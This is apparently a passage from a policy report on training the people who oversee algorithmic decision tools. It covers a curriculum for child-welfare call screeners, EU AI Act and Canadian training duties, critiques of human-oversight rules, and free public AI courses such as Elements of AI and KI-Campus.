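The EDPS and the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data-protection law, have both published lists of what operators should learn, the ICO's in its *Guidance on AI and data protection*. Both want operators to understand what their system can do, what its limits are and when it is likely to be wrong.

The EDPS is more specific about failures and wants trainees to see a sample of the system's wrong recommendations. The ICO focuses more on what the operator contributes. It wants reviewers to understand how their expertise should complement the system, and to have a list of factors to take into account. This comes close to critical use, and the Allegheny staff lacked it when they could not tell how to combine the model's prediction with their own assessment.

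The ICO also recommends "healthy" scepticism and a sense of how often the system could be wrong. The error rate is more useful than scepticism, if operators know how to interpret it. The ICO gives even better advice on explanations, because it expects reviewers to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting one, whereas the Polish counsellors had to justify only their changes.

A deployer would do better to draw its syllabus from both lists. Trainees who followed only the ICO's list might never see their own system fail. The EDPS's examples of failure would be more useful to trainees who also knew what they were supposed to add to the decision.

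### A curriculum for one call screener

The table combines the two lists with what researchers found at the hotline. It is for a newly hired screener who already knows child-protection work and is about to use a tool like Allegheny's.

| Subject | What the screener has to know | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and data | The score estimates court-ordered removal within two years, using county records but not the caller's story | Sort the facts from a call into those the tool has counted and those it has not |
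| Error rates | How many flagged families are at high risk, and how many high-risk families the tool misses | Work through the example of 1,000 families below |
| Failures | What missing records, understated risk and overstated risk look like | Decide closed cases with a mixture of right and wrong scores, with feedback after each |
| The screener's own biases | Deferring to the score, defending a first impression, and treating similar families differently | Decide before and after seeing the score, including on pairs of families who differ only in race or income |
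| Overrides and reasons | Who can approve an override, and what to record | Write one sentence for each decision, naming the fact that settled it |
| Families' rights | What the office must tell a family, and how the family can correct a record or complain | Explain a decision to a colleague who plays the parent |
| Changes to the model | What a new version predicts, and which mistakes are new | Decide a set of old cases again with the new scores |

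The fault in Allegheny's software would make good practice material. A zero in a family's history can mean that nothing happened, that the query failed, or that the family paid for private help and so does not appear in public records. Trainees should learn to open the original record when a zero does not fit the caller's account. They should also practice on many overstated scores, since these are the errors that experienced staff were worse at catching.

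Most scores in the exercise should be correct. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) reports an experiment in which 234 people practised finding an AI system's errors. Afterwards they relied on the system less, but not more appropriately, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses so early. The trainer therefore has to count both the correct scores that trainees reject and the incorrect ones they accept.

A course should cover the screener's own biases as well as the tool's faults, because the screener's judgment is not necessarily safer. Before the tool was introduced, Allegheny's staff screened in Black children more often than White children, particularly among reports with high scores. Rittenhouse finds that the tool reduced racial disparities in screening decisions and in removals from home. According to the county's account of an earlier version of that research, the gap in screening among the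 highest-risk reports shrank from 10.6% to 1.8%. De-Arteaga and her co-authors, who studied only the period through the end of 2017, found no significant change.

These results mean that an override can bring back a bias that the score had reduced, though they don't mean the tool is fair in every case. Screeners could use the matched pairs of families in the table to check whether their own decisions are bringing back bias.

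**Overrides and reasons.** Screeners who override a score should give a reason that a supervisor can check and weigh, such as "The grandmother has moved in and is not in our records." "The model lacks context" should not count. Reasons for accepting a score can be equally short. Somebody has to read these reasons. If several screeners had written in the same month that the tool seemed to have missed a family's earlier reports, the county might have found its software fault sooner.

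Allegheny plans to give screeners individual feedback on which kinds of override improve or weaken their performance. This could help a lot, because screeners otherwise rarely learn how a case turned out. But the county first has to decide what counts as good performance. If the measure is whether a removal followed, agreeing with the tool will tend to look like good judgment, and a screener who correctly saw that a child needed help short of removal will seem to have made a mistake.

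**Families' rights.** The law varies by place, so trainers have to add the local rules. Trainees should also hear why families object to these tools. In one study that the county summarises, researchers held discussions with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others. Many feared that such tools widen surveillance and repeat existing racism, and wanted affected families to have more say. The county replies that these worries did not appear justified and that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. Even if the county is right, a screener who has heard only its side will be poorly prepared to answer a parent's complaint.

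**Changes to the model.** The county introduced the first version in August 2016 and the second in December 2018, according to Allegheny County (2019), and it was using a third by July 2019. The first version predicted both removal and another report to the hotline, and displayed the higher score. The county later dropped the prediction of another report because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. A score of 19 therefore looked the same on the screen but had a different meaning. A screener who had spent two years learning what a 19 usually meant would have needed both a memo explaining the change and practice with the new scores.

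Nobody has tested this curriculum as a whole, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. Practice on failures has the best support. That support comes from the Berlin experiments, which used students and gave them much clearer evidence than a hotline call provides. If the county could spare only a day, it would do best to spend most of it on closed cases and the rest on the data the tool receives. In April 2024, nearly eight years after the tool's launch, Allegheny County was still planning an onboarding module on the tool's science and use.

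### An exercise with 1,000 families

Workers can do the exercise on error rates by hand. Suppose the hotline receives reports about 1,000 families, of whom 50 are at high risk. The tool flags 80% of the high-risk families and 10% of the others. How likely is a flagged family to be at high risk?

A tempting answer is 80%, but that is the share of high-risk families whom the tool flags. The trainee has to count the flagged families instead:

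- Of the 50 high-risk families, the tool flags 40.
- Of the other 950, it flags 95.
- It therefore flags 135 families, and 40 of these, or about 30%, are at high risk.

Most flags are wrong even though the tool is fairly accurate, because far more families are at lower risk than at high risk. So that trainees don't dismiss the flags, the next step is to look at the 865 unflagged families, of whom 10, or about 1.2%, are at high risk. A flagged family is roughly 25 times as likely to be at high risk as an unflagged one. A flag therefore justifies looking closely at a family, but not assuming that it is at high risk.

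The trainer then adds information the tool does not have. Suppose callers describe a certain danger, such as a small child left alone at night, in 60% of reports about high-risk families and 20% of reports about other families. Suppose also that among families with the same true risk, callers mention this danger equally often whether or not the tool has flagged the family.

| Family | Number | At high risk | Share |
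|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, caller describes the danger | 43 | 24 | 56% |
| Flagged, caller does not | 92 | 16 | 17% |
| Not flagged, caller describes the danger | 177 | 6 | 3% |
| Not flagged, caller does not | 688 | 4 | 0.6% |

For a flagged family, the caller's account can raise the risk from 30% to 56% or lower it to 17%. Adjusting the risk this way is an example of critical use, and it requires the screener to know which data the tool uses. If the caller only mentions an earlier report that the tool has already counted, the risk should stay at about 30%, because raising it to 56% would count that report twice.

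Deciding which families to investigate requires both the table and a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. If the county considers missing a high-risk family ten times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, it should investigate whenever the risk is above one in eleven (about 9%). That means visiting all 135 flagged families, including those where the caller did not describe the danger. If it considers the two mistakes equally bad, it should visit only the 43 families in the top row, and 26 of the 50 high-risk families will go without a visit. Screeners need to know which policy they are applying, or each will choose their own.

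Finally, the trainer should replace the invented figures with local ones. If only 25 in 1,000 families in a county were at high risk and the tool flagged the same percentage of each group as before, about 17% of its flags would be right instead of 30%. A screener who moved to that county would need to learn the new figure, even if the software was the same.

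## Legal duties to train operators in the European Union and Canada

Deployers often put off training, and one way to make them provide it is a legal duty, which both the European Union and Canada impose. The EU weakened one duty in July 2026 and postponed another, and Canada amended its rules in June 2025, so many descriptions of both are out of date.

### Two duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals separately with general knowledge of AI and the ability to oversee a particular system. Article 4, on AI literacy, covers nearly every organisation that builds AI or uses it at work. Articles 14 and 26, on human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, education, migration and access to benefits.

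Article 4 covers both a recruiter who drafts emails with a chatbot and a contractor who runs software on a company's behalf. The consolidated text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines AI literacy just as broadly and does not require knowledge of any particular system.

The EU AI Act divides human oversight duties between provider and deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the support they need. The Act uses the word "operator" for organisations such as providers, deployers and importers, not for the staff who review the output.

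| | AI literacy (Article 4) | Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26(2)) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | AI systems in general | High-risk systems only |
| People | Staff and others who operate or use AI for the organisation | The people assigned to oversee the system |
| What the organisation owes | Measures that support AI literacy | From the provider, a system that people can oversee; from the deployer, overseers with competence, training, authority and support |
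| Start | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

Article 26(2) fits the evidence on oversight quite well, because it requires more than training. A job centre that trained its counsellors but gave them no real authority to change a score would not comply. But the article does not cover targets and bonuses, which caused much of the harm in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

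The AI Act also doesn't set a minimum number of training hours, a test or an interval for refresher training, whereas the EU's rules for airport X-ray screeners set all three. The Act covers too many jobs for a single number of hours to make sense, but it could still have required each deployer to test its overseers on the system they use.

Article 14 mentions automation bias but only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. This is a modest aim, since most of the Berlin students who were only warned still overlooked the first missed alarm.

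The Act also leaves out several kinds of operator. It exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so its training duties would not cover Patriot crews. It leaves most requirements for aircraft and airport security equipment to aviation law, which is stricter about training. The Polish profiling software might also have fallen outside the Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs and, according to its recitals, excludes those that only carry out rules written by people.

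### What changed in Article 4

The 2024 version of Article 4 required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this requirement on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but under a new sentence, they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

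The change is smaller than it first appears, because "to their best extent" was never a guarantee either. But under the old wording, an inspector could ask about results. If a benefits office showed all its staff the same one-hour webinar, an inspector could have asked whether the caseworkers now knew enough. Today the office can reply that it supported their learning and does not have to bring them to a particular level.

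Organisations must take into account what their staff already know, the context in which they will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it. An organisation that gives a receptionist and a fraud investigator the same webinar does none of this, so it might be in breach even though it has trained them.

The new article also requires the European Commission and the member states to help organisations comply, especially smaller ones, and the Commission must publish practical examples. The AI Board, which brings together representatives of the member states, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives. These examples and recommendations could matter more than the change of verb if they steer organisations towards practice with real failures, but less if they are just another list of topics.

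The consolidated text is the better source for checking the duty, since many web pages still show the 2024 wording. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the amendment correctly, but under a heading about an obligation to "ensure a sufficient AI literacy level", which the amendment removed.

### The negotiation over who should be responsible

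In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing the duty from firms. Instead, the Commission and the member states would have encouraged firms to teach their staff. The Commission argued that one rule could not suit every kind of organisation, that the cost of compliance burdened small firms most, and that firms should treat AI literacy as a priority whether or not the law required it.

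A bakery that writes its menus with a chatbot has little in common with a hospital that reads scans with AI, and a duty that covers both is bound to be vague. General AI courses also have weaker evidence behind them than any other operator training. A duty to provide AI literacy may therefore mostly create demand for courses that do little to improve oversight.

The Council, which represents national governments, also favoured a voluntary model, as part of a wider effort to make the Act simpler and cheaper to follow. Under this model, governments offer courses and share good examples, and firms take part because it is useful to them. But the firms that most need training may be the least likely to volunteer.

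According to Cuatrecasas, the European Parliament's position of March 2026 rejected removing the obligation and instead proposed a duty to "support" AI literacy, which the final wording follows almost word for word. The EDPS and the EU's other data-protection authorities had also advised keeping the duty on organisations and adding public support. The argument for keeping it on organisations is that the deployer chooses the system, decides who uses it and controls their working hours, so it can give caseworkers time for training, which a government can't do by putting a course online.

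The delay to the high-risk rules strengthened Parliament's case because, without Article 4, the Act would have required no training for operators until December 2027. But Parliament dropped the word "ensure" in its own proposal, so the other side did not force the weaker wording on it at the end.

Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (2026).

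The Commission's objection to a single rule for everyone supports requiring specific training more than it supports having no duty to train. The Act already has a more specific rule in Article 26(2), but the Omnibus postponed it.

### When the high-risk duties start

Deployers were originally due to comply with Article 26(2) from 2 August 2026. The date is now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The earlier date would normally apply to a system that scores benefit claims, and the later date to AI for colonoscopy, which is a medical device.

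The Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether technical standards and other compliance tools were ready. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. With fixed dates, a deployer at least knows when its staff have to be trained.

Some systems will remain exempt after the relevant date. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before then can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. The exemption also covers organisations that use these systems, so an employer that buys an established recruitment tool in 2028 may not have to train anyone under Article 26(2). The 2024 Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

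This exemption has an odd effect on training, because operators of an old system need to know its faults at least as much as operators of a new one do, and the old system's deployer has had time to identify them.

Data-protection law applies in the meantime and restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. A decision still counts as one of these if the person reviewing it lacks the authority or competence to change the outcome. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) advises that the more a system could harm people's rights, the more formal and robust its oversight should be, supported by training and technical safeguards.

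### Who enforces the duties

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems under the Act, and the EDPS does so for the EU's own institutions. Since the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. Exceptions include systems used by police, border authorities and financial institutions. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines.

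The two training duties carry different penalties. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The Act sets no maximum fine for breaching Article 4, so any penalty depends on national law.

Each member state also decides whether, and to what extent, its public authorities can be fined. A welfare office that assigns untrained staff to a high-risk system might therefore risk a fine in one country but only a reprimand in another. This gap is serious because many of the people with the most to lose from a wrong decision are dealing with a public authority.

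Compliance will also be hard to prove. An inspector checking Article 4 can ask for slides and attendance lists, which show that staff sat through a course. Article 26(2) requires operators to have the necessary competence, which is harder to check because an attendance list does not show it. A deployer that had tested whether its caseworkers caught planted errors would have much better evidence, and would also learn whether the training had worked.

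### Canada's levels of training

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has set rules for federal departments since 2019. It is an internal government policy and does not bind private companies. The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, but it does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency.

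Within those institutions, the directive reaches further than the AI Act in the kinds of software it covers. It applies to software that assists or replaces human judgment, even if the software uses fixed rules instead of machine learning or only gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation. It would probably have covered the Polish profiling tool. It does not cover software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18.

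The amount of training a department must provide depends on the system's impact level, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high). The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set simple requirements that increased with the impact level. In November 2024, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* proposed a different set of graduated requirements.

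| Impact level | 2023 rules | Proposal of November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| I | No training | Training for each role in using the system and explaining it in general terms |
| II | Documentation on the system's design and functions | The same as Level I |
| III | Documentation and completed courses | Training for each role that includes technical aspects and recurs |
| IV | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion | The same as Level III |

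The proposal would fix the worst feature of the old tiered requirements, which gave operators of Level I systems no training and operators of Level II systems only something to read. It also specifies that each employee who develops, uses, manages or makes decisions relating to a system needs training. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) says the reason was to be more precise about training at every level.

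But it drops the requirement to verify that staff have completed their courses. The loss is limited, since an officer can finish a course without learning to recognise errors. Still, a department that doesn't record who has been trained will find it hard to enforce recurring training.

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the main improvements as transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, and consistency with other policies, and does not mention training. Later official guidance cites section numbers that match neither the proposal nor the 2023 text, so the amended directive must differ from the proposal. Departments therefore need to check the training row in Appendix C of the current directive, since neither the 2023 requirements nor the proposal is a safe guide to the training they must provide.

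Under another proposal, departments would record complaints, unexpected effects and every human override of the system, then use these records to find and correct problems. This could help operators more than the courses, because the records could expose software faults like Allegheny County's and supply real examples of mistakes for the next round of training.

### How a system gets its impact level

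A department finds a system's level by filling in the questionnaire described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, sets the level. Level II begins at 26%, Level III at 51% and Level IV at 76%.

If a department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, it takes 15% off the system's risk score. For example, a system with 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, is Level III. With 62 or more points for safeguards, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it becomes Level II. That reduction would have replaced compulsory courses with documentation under the 2023 rules, and removed the requirement to repeat the training under the proposal.

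Rewarding safeguards makes sense, but letting them reduce training is risky, because many safeguards depend on people who know how to use them. The instructions also direct a department that does not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it means that ignorance makes a system look safer.

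The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system used to manage Employment Insurance work gave the system 30 points for risk, which placed it at Level I, a low level, under the rules that applied before 2025. (On the current scale, 30 points would be about 18% of the maximum.) Its 29 points for safeguards did not reduce the risk score. For this level, the assessment lists the requirements for peer review, public notice and training as "None".

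Yet the department relied on people's judgment as one of this system's safeguards. Officers recalculate a claim if a client asks about the file, and a separate branch reviews certain issues to make sure the results are accurate and fair. The directive did not require the department to teach these staff anything about the software. The department may have trained them anyway, since the directive sets only a minimum.

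A second set of *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a system meant to reduce a backlog of Employment Insurance claims, required documentation on the system's design and functions but no training course. The system could issue decisions without direct human involvement. If no officer reviews a case before the decision, training reviewers matters less than testing the software and making decisions easy to appeal.

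Departments also have to reassess a system when its functions or scope change. However, the government's guide does not count routine retraining as a significant change if the model's capabilities and functioning stay much the same. A retrained model can be just as accurate as before but make different mistakes. Departments could use recurring courses to show operators the new mistakes, but only if someone had looked for them.

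No regulator fines a Canadian department that ignores these duties. The Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance, but under the 2023 text the Treasury Board decided the consequences, which could be any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. Most of the pressure to comply comes from publicity, because departments must publish their assessments. A journalist or a union can therefore see when a system's training requirement is "None", whereas outsiders usually can't find out what training a private company in Europe requires.

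### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They follow wrong advice, reject good advice and fail to correct unfair results. The rules still make a system look safe, so a government can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm that it might otherwise have had to abandon, and point to the person overseeing it when somebody objects.

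A duty to train can add to this reassurance, as a Canadian example shows. Before Canada's immigration department (IRCC) launched a model that assesses applicants' eligibility for certain work permits, another department warned that officers who knew the model had found an applicant eligible might be less strict when checking whether the person could be admitted to Canada. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* reports that training was among the measures taken in response. A few officers tried out the model and looked for problems, and the whole team received a recorded virtual session before the launch on 7 November 2023. IRCC believed that its measures would mitigate the risk.

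They may have, but a recorded session is weak evidence for that belief. Only a small minority of officers tried out the model, which gave them something closer to the practice with failures that worked in Berlin. The department could have tested its belief by giving officers matched files, some with the model's positive assessment and some without, and comparing how strictly they checked each set. It could also have hidden the assessment at that step, as Allegheny County hides its score from the investigators who visit families.

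Green proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with "institutional oversight." An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead.

One reply is that neither legal regime relies on operators alone. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their data and meet accuracy standards, and it treats human oversight as a way to deal with the risks that remain. Canada requires an impact assessment and testing before launch, and outside review at the higher impact levels. At Level IV, the 2023 text also required Treasury Board approval. The Canadian requirements come fairly close to Green's first stage, but departments do not have to show that their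 officers can catch the system's errors.

People can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively. Allegheny's hotline staff coped fairly well with scores that were too low, and the Berlin students did better after practising with missed alarms. Both results have limits, but they show that performance depends on the task and the preparation. The EDPS accepts part of Green's argument when it warns that how well oversight works depends significantly on its design and implementation.

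Green's argument does defeat the assumption that a trained reviewer is a safeguard until somebody proves otherwise. A training duty could meet the objection if deployers had to test their operators on known errors before launch, and publish how many errors the operators caught and how many correct outputs they wrongly changed. A department whose officers failed the test would have to improve the training, change the system or drop it. Even then, training could not settle the political question of whether a government should score people for a given purpose, and good test results should not end that debate.

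Operators also need training because a system that has passed every institutional review will still get some cases wrong. If it misjudges an applicant with an unusual income, for example, that applicant needs someone who can recognize the mistake.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects that operators take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares them to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that operators protect the technology and the organisations behind it, at their own expense. Elish's examples include the Air France 447 crash, after which public attention focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the design of the automation.

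The reprimand that an Army board recommended for the Patriot tactical director fits this description well, because the Army itself had taught its crews to trust the system.

Compulsory training could make the problem worse. Suppose a caseworker takes a course on automation bias, signs a form to confirm it, and later approves a wrong refusal while 60 more files are waiting. The form is then evidence that the caseworker knew better. Without it, the office would at least have to explain why it put an untrained person in charge of the check.

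The law offers operators some protection. Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act makes the deployer responsible for providing competent people, and the fine for a breach falls on the deployer, not on the caseworker. The article also requires authority and support, so an organisation can't meet the duty with a certificate alone. One could argue that an operator given two minutes per file lacked that support. The Act also lets member states pass laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, which could include a rule against punishing reasonable overrides.

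These protections don't stop an employer from disciplining a caseworker under ordinary employment rules, and they won't help much if the only surviving record is the operator's signature. Operators would be better protected if the deployer also had to record their workload, the information on their screen and any earlier warnings about the same fault. Canada's proposed log of overrides and complaints would cover some of this, because it would show whether staff had reported a problem before it harmed somebody.

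Leaving operators untrained would not protect them from blame either. Hawley objected to the reprimand on the grounds that the Patriot crews had done what the Army taught them, and he could make that argument only because there was a record of what they had been taught. If a deployer has to document the content of its training, and not just attendance, an operator can use those records against it, including to show that the course never mentioned the fault that caused the harm.

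## Finland's free AI course, and who should provide lifelong learning

Employers have a legal reason to train their staff, but nobody has to train the applicants whose claims a system decides, or people between jobs. Finland has tried to reach everyone with Elements of AI, a free online course that more than two million people have signed up for since 2018. Germany pays for a wider collection of free courses. Such courses can teach a caseworker how AI works in general, but not how a particular benefits system goes wrong.

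### What Elements of AI teaches

The University of Helsinki and the Finnish technology company Reaktor launched the course in May 2018. Their first goal was to teach 1% of Finns, about 54,000 people, what AI is and what opportunities it brings, according to the University of Helsinki's *Finland is challenging the entire world to understand AI*. Nearly 90,000 people from 80 countries enrolled within four months. In 2019 Finland held the presidency of the Council of the EU and offered the course to all Europeans, now aiming to reach 1% of EU citizens.

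The course's six chapters cover what AI is, how it solves problems, where people use it, machine learning, neural networks and the effects on society. Learners don't need to know programming or advanced mathematics. In *Open Online Course Elements of AI*, Aschemann estimates that the course takes 30 to 60 hours.

The course consists of text and exercises, with no videos. Software marks the multiple-choice questions. For the other exercises, learners write short answers, such as a definition of AI in their own words. At least three other learners grade each answer, and a teacher decides whether it passes. To get a certificate, a learner must complete 90% of the exercises and get at least half of those right.

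### Who took it, and what they could do afterwards

In the first three years, more than 680,000 people started the course and more than 80,000 finished it. Heintz and Roos (2021), in *Elements of AI*, give a completion rate of 11.9% worldwide and 19.4% in Sweden. Both are good for a free online course compared with the 3.1% average on edX, a large course platform.

Linköping University in Sweden offers credits for the same material, and 48% of the 5,420 people who registered for them passed. The prospect of credits may have motivated some people to finish. But learners could also register after finishing the online course, which would raise the pass rate even if the credits motivated nobody.

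If the worldwide completion rate still holds, about 240,000 of the two million people who signed up have finished. More than 2% of Finns had taken part by about the end of 2021, according to the Finnish Government's *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans*, so Finland easily beat its first target. The European target of 1% of EU citizens was much harder, because it meant reaching about 4.5 million people, more than twice the number who have signed up worldwide.

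The course attracted groups that are usually underrepresented in computer science. About 40% of participants are women, which the Elements of AI website says is more than double the average for computer science courses. A quarter are over 45. Teemu Roos, the Helsinki professor who developed the course, says most participants wanted skills for work. The University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI has introduced one million people to the basics* reports that 250 Finnish companies had used the course to train employees by 2023.

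These figures measure how many people the course reached, but not what they could do afterwards. Swedish students rated the credit course 4.4 out of 5, which measures how much they liked it. The closest thing to a test of knowledge is the exam Linköping University sets before it awards credits. It has six questions, one for each chapter, and students need four points out of six to pass. They get one attempt at each exam, but a new one appears about once a month.

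If each question is worth one point, a student who can answer half of questions like these has about a 34% chance of passing on one attempt (22/64) and a 72% chance of passing within three. This standard is reasonable for a short introductory course but far too low for deciding who may review other people's benefit claims.

### KI-Campus and a course from IBM

KI-Campus ("AI Campus") is a German platform with dozens of free courses from different universities and companies. The federal government paid for its development, and the Stifterverband, a non-profit that supports education and research, has committed to the platform until 2030. Private donors include a Mercedes-Benz fund. Registered users grew from about 25,000 at the end of 2022 to more than 75,000 two years later, according to the project's final report, KI-Campus (2025). The government is now providing about €6.9 million more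 for work with universities between January 2026 and March 2029, according to KI-Campus' *Strengthen AI competences at higher education institutions*.

The main advantage over a single course is that people can choose material for their own job. The Charité hospital in Berlin offers a series for doctors, and the University of Lübeck and a software company offer one on AI in public administration. A caseworker would probably learn more from the public administration series than from a chapter on neural networks, but it covers public offices in general and not the specific software that caseworker uses.

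By the end of 2025, KI-Campus had about 125,000 learners and had issued more than 60,000 certificates, according to *AI Campus Wrapped 2025* (Laux and Lawrence, 2025). One person can earn several certificates, so these figures don't show that half of the learners finished a course. Many learners don't want a certificate. In a user survey, 62.2% wanted to stay up to date in their profession, but only 35.5% were aiming for a certificate. In another survey, 91% of 3,812 learners said they would recommend the platform (KI-Campus, 2025). That figure, like the Swedish ratings, measures satisfaction.

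The most popular new course of 2025 was about the EU's AI Act, which had just introduced a duty to support AI literacy. An IBM course that gives an overview of AI in less than two hours came second. It is the first part of a six-part series, and anyone who completes the series gets a "micro-degree" from IBM and KI-Campus.

IBM sells AI software and consulting, so it benefits if people who take its course later choose AI products, especially IBM's. This doesn't make the course wrong or biased. One part covers fairness, explainability and data protection, and IBM has experts who can explain AI well. But a company has little reason to use a free introduction to show how its own products fail, or to suggest that an office might be better off without AI. The joint certificate also gives a company's course the credibility of a public platform. KI-Campus could reduce this problem by having an independent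 reviewer check company courses and set the final test.

IBM's series is one of many. *From Understanding to Creation* (2026) lists courses from OpenAI and Google, alongside university programmes, among those that teach AI literacy on a large scale. MinnaLearn, the company that now runs Elements of AI with the university, also sells employers a 60-minute staff course, while the free course takes at least 30 hours. Its longer programme, *Elements of AI for Business*, includes eight hours of study, workshops and a four-hour experiment at work. The experiment is the most promising part for operators, because they could use it to look for mistakes in their own system.

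### Why one qualification is not enough

A doctor who qualifies at 30 may work for another 35 years, and AI changes far faster than that. In 2017, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that computers did worse than people on even the easiest questions in its adult literacy test. By 2023, experts thought AI could answer about 80% of the questions, and they expected it to manage the whole test by 2026. *Skill needs and policies in the age of artificial intelligence*, a chapter Lassebie (2023) wrote for the OECD, reports both results. People can also lose skills they had when they qualified, and an update to a system can make operators' knowledge of its mistakes out of date. Training on a specific system therefore needs repeating more often than general courses.

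People affected by automated decisions also need some knowledge to challenge them. An applicant who knows that a benefits system uses only tax records can point out that a payment was a one-off. Employers have no reason to teach this to the public, which is one of the best arguments for state-funded courses. But knowledge is not enough if people don't know that an automated system was used to assess them, or have no way to appeal, as happened to some unemployed people in Poland.

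The economic argument is that employers provide too little training because trained staff can leave. Suppose a course costs an employer €1,000 per person and is worth €500 a year. The employer gains €500 if the person stays for three years. If the person leaves after one, the employer loses €500 and the next employer gets the benefit without paying for it.

This applies best to general AI skills, which many employers value. Other employers have no reason to pay more for someone who knows the faults of one office's software. But the office itself may not think it worth training caseworkers to spot those faults, because when they miss a wrong refusal, the applicant suffers most of the harm.

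Lassebie gives two other reasons why firms may train too little. Firms and workers lack information about AI and about relevant courses, and some of the benefits go to society rather than to the firm. But Lassebie writes that whether market failures really keep training too low "still needs to be proved". If information is the main problem, a publicity campaign may do more good than subsidies.

Many firms do train their staff. In OECD surveys of finance and manufacturing in seven countries, five of them European, 64% of finance firms and 71% of manufacturers that had adopted AI retrained workers when their skill needs changed. More than half of the workers who used AI said their employer had provided or paid for training. But a large minority had none, and where the AI was easy to use, training was often just a webinar or a presentation. The surveys were done before most offices had chatbots,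 so they provide little information about people who have since started using AI without being asked to.

### Who is left out

In the European Union, the rate of participation in education and training is on average 8 percentage points lower among adults with low skills than among other adults. The gap is 2 points in Hungary and 19 in Switzerland. Age makes a bigger difference. In 2015, participation among people over 53 was about 22 points lower than among those aged 25 to 53, on average across the countries the OECD surveyed. These figures cover all training, not just training in AI.

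A free course does not close these gaps by itself. *Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence*, by Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues, describes a free course for the public that ran in Cyprus and Greece from April to June 2025. It had eight units with short videos, quizzes and weekly live sessions. Participants kept a log of the AI they used in daily life and judged how far they could trust it. Of the 343 people who registered, 169 finished.

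| Highest education | At the start (306 people) | Among those who finished (169 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Master's degree or doctorate | 77% | 78% |
| Bachelor's degree | 20% | 18% |
| High school only | 2% | 3% |

Half of the participants dropped out, but this hardly changed the group's makeup. People with less education were missing from the start, so making the course easier to finish would not have brought them in. Kasinidou and colleagues had advertised on social media, and they now plan to recruit a more diverse group. The course did reach some likely operators, since a fifth of those who finished worked in public administration.

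Huegle, Michaeli and Seegerer (2024) note that open online courses often have high dropout and unequal access. A government that pays only for such courses may therefore spend most of the money on people who already have the most education. Lassebie writes that low-skilled adults train less partly because they lack time, money and basic skills, and that employers are less likely to train them. Personal guidance, short modules and financial support could all help. The cheapest option may be to let people learn during paid working hours.

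### Completion is not competence

People who finished the course in Cyprus and Greece rated their own AI literacy at 4.06 out of 5, up from 3.78 before it. Their ratings for recognising, using and evaluating AI all rose, but their rating for ethics barely moved, from 3.99 to 4.03. Yet 94.4% of those who filled in the evaluation form said they could now explain the ethical and social issues that AI raises. Both answers could be honest, because the two questionnaires asked about slightly different things, but they give very different impressions of the course. Neither questionnaire tested whether people could spot an unfair decision.

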